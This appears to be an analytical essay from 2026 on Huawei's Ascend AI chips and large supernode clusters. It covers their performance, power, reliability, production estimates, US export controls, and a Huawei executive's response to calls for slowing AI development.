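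Commercial use began on a small scale in late 2026. The first cluster built on the 950DT started operating in mid-November in a southern Chinese coastal city, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Xu had said in September that 950DT supernodes were still in testing, whereas the company keynote claimed commercial use at scale. The November start supports Xu's account, unless the keynote meant supernodes built on the cheaper 950PR. The cluster serves foreign customers and cost 1 billion yuan, enough for at most 4,000 chips at 250,000 yuan a card. Huawei Cloud opened an Ascend 950 cluster service to customers abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

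### Peerium and the 256,000-card cluster

In September 2026 Huawei named the overall design Peerium. Its central idea is to nest the cycle of calculation, exchange and barrier. Chips in one cabinet complete many short cycles among themselves for each longer cycle with the rest of the supernode, and supernodes synchronise with one another even less often. Xu says this will let a million processors work as one computer.

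Liao is more careful about which jobs suit such a machine. Problems that engineers can split into smaller copies of themselves, such as AI training, can spread across the whole system. He recommends keeping other problems, such as searches through highly irregular networks, inside a single supernode. His paper gives a barrier time of under ten microseconds for about 8,000 nodes but no figure for a million.

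Xu argued that Nvidia could not build such a computer because its links slow down too much outside the cabinet. By his figures, bandwidth in Nvidia's NVL72 falls from 1.8 TB/s within a cabinet to 0.2 TB/s between cabinets, while UnifiedBus provides up to 0.8 TB/s between cabinets. He said Nvidia had originally wanted to join 256 GPUs but had to settle for 72. Nvidia did announce a 256-GPU system in 2022 and then dropped it, but Patel and colleagues say this was because the optical links and extra layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia could avoid those problems by putting better chips in one cabinet, which Huawei couldn't do.

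Xu said Huawei is already deploying and testing a 256,000-card cluster. Liao said the size matches the needs of Chinese labs that plan to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters, and the power the grid can deliver to one campus. Neither named the customer or said how many cards were running. If the cluster uses 950DTs, few can have been running in September, because volume supply of that chip had not begun. The AI company DeepSeek reportedly plans a site of similar scale in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 950DTs, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

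### A simulated gain in utilisation

Xu said that supernodes had been proven to raise MFU substantially but gave no figure. Huawei's publicity text, carried by 财经网, gives one from a simulation by the company's Markov laboratory. The simulation compared two 100,000-chip clusters, one made of supernodes with about 4,000 chips each and the other of eight-chip servers. The supernode cluster had 2.75 times the MFU of the other.

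With the same peak compute, a gain this large would cut a job's time to 1/2.75 of what it was, or 36%. At least 64% of the time in the server cluster must therefore be waste that supernodes can recover. (The Chinese wording could also mean an increase *of* 2.75 times, which would require 73%.) According to the same text, communication takes up more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters. Eliminating 40% would raise utilisation to only about 1.7 times its original level, since 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67. Either communication took up far more than 40% in the simulated cluster, or the supernodes also saved time in some other way, perhaps by losing less to failures. Huawei's text doesn't break down the gain.

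Eight-chip servers are also a weak baseline. Nvidia's NVL72 already joins 72 much stronger GPUs with fast links, so the gain over Nvidia's current systems would be smaller.

### Measurements on real workloads

The most detailed measurements come from engineers at Huawei and the Chinese start-up SiliconFlow. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips in CloudMatrix384, the cloud version of the Atlas 900 A3. Each Ascend 910C read 5,655 tokens of prompt per second and generated 1,943 tokens of answer per second. Published figures for Nvidia's H100 were 6,288 and 2,172, so the 910C was about 10% slower at both tasks.

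However, the 910C has only about three-quarters of the H100's peak 8-bit compute. Per unit of peak compute, it processed 18% more prompt tokens and generated 17% more answer tokens than the H100. The prompt result is good evidence that Huawei can keep its chips busy, but the answer result is weaker evidence because memory bandwidth usually limits answer generation more than arithmetic does. The paper's abstract gives a higher prompt speed of 6,688 tokens per second, but this projection assumes a perfect division of work among the chips.

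The links seem to account for part of the result. With the model's experts spread over 256 processors, collecting their outputs took 149 microseconds on the supernode and 360 on Nvidia H800s in a conventional network. Zuo and colleagues also tried a common technique, processing one batch of requests while the data for another is in transit. This made answer generation only 6% to 9% faster, compared with a reported 35% on H100 clusters. They attribute the smaller gain to the supernode's shorter waits for data.

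These tests used a few hundred chips, while Huawei's plans involve hundreds of thousands. Even at this size, when the engineers spread the experts over 256 processors instead of eight, the bandwidth for sending tokens to them fell from 71 to 54 GB/s per processor, which the paper calls a scalability bottleneck. The Nvidia systems used for comparison were also older and lacked fast links between servers.

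Public evidence on training is thinner. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on about 1,000 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all the parameters, so the chips had to hold and update the whole model. But post-training refines a finished model and usually takes much less computing than creating one. The 1,000 chips would fit in three Atlas 900 A3s. Huawei says that developers have trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend, but does not give their sizes. Xu called the 950DT's training tests very good and expects many Chinese models to train on it from 2027.

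### Power, space, failures and software

Making up for weaker chips by using more of them takes more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated that a CloudMatrix384 has almost double the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 but uses 4.1 times as much electricity, or 2.5 times as much per calculation. Its earlier figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, were 559 kilowatts for the CloudMatrix384 and 145 for the NVL72, or 2.3 times as much per calculation.

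The Atlas 950 may be less efficient still. Its product page lists about 100 kilowatts for a cabinet of 64 chips, or 3.2 watts per trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 1.9 watts for the CloudMatrix384. The 950's figure drops to 1.7 watts in FP8, and 100 kilowatts may be the maximum rather than typical use. At 100 kilowatts per cabinet, the compute cabinets of a full SuperCluster would draw about 820 megawatts, not counting the communications cabinets and most of the cooling.

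Patel and colleagues don't think power will hold China back, because since 2011 the country has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. Huawei is also trying to cut the power its links use. Its new optical module, Hi-ONE, sits about five centimetres from the AI chip, which shortens the copper connection. By Huawei's figures, 5,500 of these modules replace 48,000 ordinary ones in a 960 supernode and save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts per AI chip, which is useful but small compared with the roughly 1,500 watts per chip in an Atlas 950 cabinet.

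Liao defends the floor space by arguing that data centre space is cheap and chips are expensive. Optical links let Huawei spread the cabinets out, which makes them easier to cool. The argument is reasonable for one supernode of 1,000 m², but a SuperCluster would need about 64,000 m² for its supernodes alone.

Failures are harder to dismiss, because a system with more parts breaks down more often. Xu acknowledged that the losses can be huge when a single card fails or suddenly slows down during training. The CloudMatrix384 has 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per AI chip. Huawei says its redesigned links are 100 times more reliable and the 960 supernode will be available 99.8% of the time. But a large training job may need many supernodes at once. If failures are independent and there are no spares, all 25 supernodes in a 100,000-chip cluster would be available together 95% of the time (0.998²⁵),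 and all 125 in a 512,000-chip cluster 78% of the time. Operators can keep spare supernodes or continue with fewer, but both options leave fewer of the already scarce chips for training.

Liao says software was the first obstacle for Ascend customers. Researchers had learned to program with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and two years ago Ascend was still enormously difficult to use. He says the gap is now much smaller because leading labs have begun writing their most demanding code in newer languages that depend less on CUDA. Results from Zuo and colleagues give his claim some support. Their code for one of DeepSeek-R1's main operations used 65.4% of the Ascend chip's peak compute, almost the same as the 66.7% that DeepSeek's own code achieved on an H800. However, Huawei's engineers had tuned the Ascend code for one well-known model. Xu told journalists that Huawei also offers customers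 engineers to help raise utilisation, which suggests that many customers still find this difficult to do alone.

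## What his statements mean for export controls and the pace of AI

Huawei can join chips into larger machines, but its total compute is still limited by how many chips it can make. One Atlas 950 SuperCluster, the largest system Huawei planned to sell in 2026, needs 524,288 Ascend 950DTs, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of them that year. By Epoch's figures, Nvidia makes enough chips to match the SuperCluster's peak compute about every four days. China's access to AI compute therefore depends less on the size of Huawei's largest machine than on Huawei's total output and how many foreign chips Chinese companies can buy or rent.

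### Huawei's total compute

Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on Huawei's memory supply, which it considers the tightest limit on the company's production. It worked out how many chips each source of memory could support, then converted the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. A 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8. The last column of the table applies those ratios to Epoch's chip counts.

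| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% at the edge of Epoch's confidence intervals. Over 40% of Huawei's compute would depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

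Epoch also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In that case Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, because it has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028 Chinese memory makers should have narrowed the HBM gap to 11 times, but faster Nvidia chips would widen the gap in compute per gigabyte to 9 times, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead. Huawei will probably do better than this, because the calculation leaves out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR, which makes up half of this year's units.

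Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, assuming a very large expansion of Chinese memory production. That is at most 18% of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Epoch expects the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding in 2030, a year before Huawei's target date for 1.4 nm-equivalent density. Nvidia should be stacking logic on a much denser process by 2028, so Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. But 12 million H100-equivalents would be more than half of Nvidia's output in 2026, and Huawei's production of compute could grow more than tenfold even if the company remains far behind Nvidia.

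These ratios compare Huawei with Nvidia, not China with the United States. Nvidia sells worldwide, and Google and others also make AI chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce. Including its domestic rivals would therefore raise the 2026 figure from just under 4% of Nvidia's output to about 5%.

*Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an American Affairs article critical of the controls, gives a higher estimate. It cites the analyst TP Huang for an upper limit of three million Chinese AI chips a year, based on 100,000 silicon wafers with 30 good dies each. If every chip were as fast as a 950, they would equal about 1.5 million H100s, or 7% of Nvidia's 2026 output. A 950 needs two dies, which would halve the number of chips. But the article also expects China's advanced factories to reach nearly 100,000 wafers a *month* by the end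 of 2026, so three million dies would take only about a month to produce. If the wafer figures are right, China has more silicon than it has memory to go with it, as Epoch also found.

### Two readings of Xu's record

Supporters of the export controls can cite Xu for much of their case. He has said that China's chip manufacturing will lag for a long time, that Huawei can't meet demand at home and that it exports very few Ascend chips. Epoch blames much of Huawei's disadvantage on the controls, which limit both the memory Huawei can buy and the machines its foundry can use.

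Critics of the controls point to who is selling chips in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called the controls a failure in May 2025, according to Deutsche Welle's *美国警告使用华为芯片 北京称“霸凌”* (2025). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from almost 95% to 50%, and customers who couldn't buy its chips bought the next best. Xu gave the critics another argument in September 2026, when he said Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China.

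Xu was cautious in Jiemian's transcript, saying that Nvidia's share is hard to count but that, on the data Huawei can collect, Ascend "should" (应该) already be ahead. The headline left out the "should". A month later, the market research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of China's AI-chip market at 34% and Huawei's at 28% for the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary that credits Reuters, gives the unit counts as 678,000 for Nvidia and 572,000 for Huawei. Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44% in a year and Huawei's had risen 86%. If both trends continued over the summer, Xu may have been right by the time he spoke.

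Counting units also gives a slow chip the same weight as a fast one. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had passed half of the market by July, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

Jeffrey Kessler's upper limit of 200,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025 also looks doubtful, since IDC counted over 300,000 shipped in the first half of that year. Kessler may have meant only chips made entirely in China, which would exclude those Huawei was still making with dies from TSMC.

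The critics' best evidence concerns chip factories. American Affairs argues that the October 2022 US restrictions on chipmaking tools created an opportunity for Chinese toolmakers, and expects that by 2028 every new Chinese chip factory will be able to run with half its tools made in China. It concludes that the US strategy of using technological choke points against China has failed. Yet it also says that Chinese firms' independence from US technology is "still quite distant", which is close to what supporters of the controls believe.

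Much of this dispute is about what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep China's compute well below America's for several years, Xu's admissions and Epoch's estimates suggest the controls are working. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, they have done badly, and selling more chips might have worked better. Huang's commercial argument is also weaker than it was. The bank Jefferies expects new US rules to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, but Nvidia says a backlog of orders from other customers will make up for it, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

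### Who pushed Nvidia out of China

Nvidia's decline in China began under US export controls. By Huang's figures, the company had already lost 45 percentage points of market share there by May 2025. The controls were the main obstacle to its sales in that period, but improving Chinese chips may also have contributed to the loss.

More recently Beijing has been the bigger obstacle, at least for the H200. The United States still bars Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from China, but in January 2026 it began considering H200 exports case by case. The chips travel from Taiwan through the United States, which collects a 25% tariff, and Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China did not let the first chips in until August. The United States allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside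 the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November, according to AsiaOne, citing Reuters. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so those chips hold about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei's entire production for 2026. The number may be too high, because Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, enough for 240,000 chips even at $10,000 each. But if it is roughly right, Beijing gave up a great deal of compute during a shortage. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says its motive was to protect demand for Chinese chips.

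Supporters of the controls can cite this episode to reply to Huang that Beijing would have limited Nvidia's sales anyway. Critics can answer that Beijing was able to refuse the H200 only because years of US controls had built up Huawei. The critics' argument fits the order of events, but it doesn't show that China would have kept buying from Nvidia without the controls.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping H200s to China. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

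Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Technopolis News, possibly in data centres abroad. Remote use is the main reason Huawei's output is a poor measure of China's access to compute. The US rule of November 2026 is meant to close this gap by bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. If the rule works, Chinese labs will depend much more on Huawei's Ascend chips.

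### Ascend outside China

Xu told journalists that Huawei had no plan to expand broadly abroad because it couldn't meet demand in China. Asked about a report that Malaysia might use the 910C, he said Huawei served the few foreign customers who couldn't buy chips elsewhere or insisted on a second supplier. He added that Ascend still lagged behind its competitors.

Foreign buyers also have a legal reason to hesitate. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Ascend chips without US approval could lead to penalties including imprisonment, fines and the loss of export rights. The warning extends the reasoning of the foreign direct product rule to users, so a company may be breaking the law if it uses a chip that a factory made with US technology but without the required licence. China's commerce ministry called this bullying and said that anyone who carried out or helped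 carry out the US measures might be violating Chinese law. A multinational company therefore risks punishment in the United States for using Ascend chips and in China for refusing them because of the guidance.

Ascend's tiny exports are weak evidence about foreign demand, because the shortage and the guidance would both keep sales low even if demand were high.

### How far to trust Xu

Xu sells the chips he describes, and he has reasons to call supply both abundant and short. Customers need to believe that Huawei can supply them for years, and Washington may relax export controls that seem to be failing. Beijing, however, is more likely to support a company that faces hardship. In 2025, Huawei's website quoted him as "confident in our ability to provide abundant computing power", but a year later he said that Huawei couldn't make enough.

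Xu's admissions deserve more weight than his boasts, though they partly serve his interests. Talk of a shortage helps to justify higher prices and puts pressure on suppliers to expand. But it also gives customers a reason to look elsewhere and Washington a reason to think its controls hurt, and outside evidence on memory and prices supports his account. He risks nothing by claiming to lead the world in linking chips or to have passed Nvidia in China, so those claims need independent figures.

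### His answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, while Huang said safety and speed were not in conflict, according to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026). China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Five days after the essay appeared, a journalist asked Xu for Huawei's view.

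Xu said that China's models were mostly open source, so anyone could see how advanced they were. He said that the leading US labs had much more compute, and that perhaps only they knew how far their own models had advanced. In his view, those labs might therefore notice risks that Chinese labs did not, and China should speed up. Published versions of his remarks differ on the details.

| Point | Reuters' English | Jiemian's Chinese, translated |
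|---|---|---|
| Do Chinese labs perceive the risks? | Perhaps they "cannot" | People in China may not feel them strongly |
| Why speed up? | To reach "the level that they could also feel the risks" | China still needs to speed up; once it really feels the risks, it may share the US labs' view |
| Development and risk | "Strike a balance" between them | Develop AI and also control its risks |

In the English version, Xu says Chinese labs should speed up until they can feel the danger, which sounds almost like seeking it out. In Jiemian's Chinese version, he says they should speed up anyway, and concern may follow later. Jiemian's version is a more ordinary position and probably closer to what he meant. However, IT之家's summary of the account Huawei itself published on 5 October also has him saying that Chinese labs should speed up to the level where they can feel the risks, so the English wording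 can't simply be a mistake by Reuters.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that US progress was faster and closer to the frontier, so "people at U.S. labs may see more dangerous things" (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Her comment supports Xu's premise about what each side can see, but not his conclusion that China should go faster.

The conclusion is much harder to defend. A lab can learn about the danger from other labs' reports without building a dangerous model itself. OpenAI said in the same week that it would regularly disclose unexpected behaviour by its models. If the risks do appear only at the frontier, racing to reach it also leaves less time to prepare for them. Xu also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since faster Chinese development means more demand for Ascend.

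Some people in China are more worried about AI than Xu suggests. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI that same month, including a threat to the political regime. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) that AI would soon match him at his own speciality and that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu worries about jobs and about a few companies controlling the best AI, whereas the US labs were warning about systems that escape human control. His post is better evidence that Chinese researchers feel trapped in a race than that they share the US labs' concerns.

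Xu was milder than much of the Chinese commentary. In the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the experts quoted treated the calls for a slowdown as a way to contain China. Xu accepted that the US labs might be seeing something real.

### Governing AI through compute

Some proposals for controlling AI focus on compute, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of chips, and governments can count and license chips more easily than software. Xu's answer fits the assumption behind these proposals that labs with more compute reach dangerous capabilities first. It also suggests a drawback of export controls. If Chinese labs will worry about these risks only once they have more powerful models, limiting their compute also delays when they might want to slow down. Supporters of controls can reply that fewer companies would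 have dangerous models in the meantime, and that Chinese concern might never lead to restraint.

Many Americans argue that the United States can't slow AI development unless China does, and that China won't. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out this reasoning. Xu's answer supports the claim that China won't slow down. But it weakens the claim that the United States can't, because a country with far more compute has some room to pause. The amount of room is uncertain because Chinese labs use Nvidia chips abroad, which makes the gap between American and Chinese labs smaller than the gap between the two countries' chipmakers.

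The form of any limit would matter to China. Freezing each country's compute at its present level would preserve the US lead and conflict with Xu's call to speed up. China could find it easier to accept a ceiling on the size of a single training system. Huawei's planned cluster of 256,000 cards would equal only about 130,000 H100s if it used 950s, so a ceiling above that level would restrict US labs first.

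Any such agreement would also need a way to check what chips China has. Washington can learn something from Nvidia's sales records but has no such records for Huawei's Ascend chips, so it will know less as Huawei replaces Nvidia. However, Huawei's dependence on weaker chips makes the largest sites easier to find. A site with 256,000 cards, at the Atlas 950's roughly 1,500 watts per chip, would draw nearly 400 megawatts, which is difficult to hide.

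The two governments are still far from anything like this. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that at their September 2026 summit they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too.
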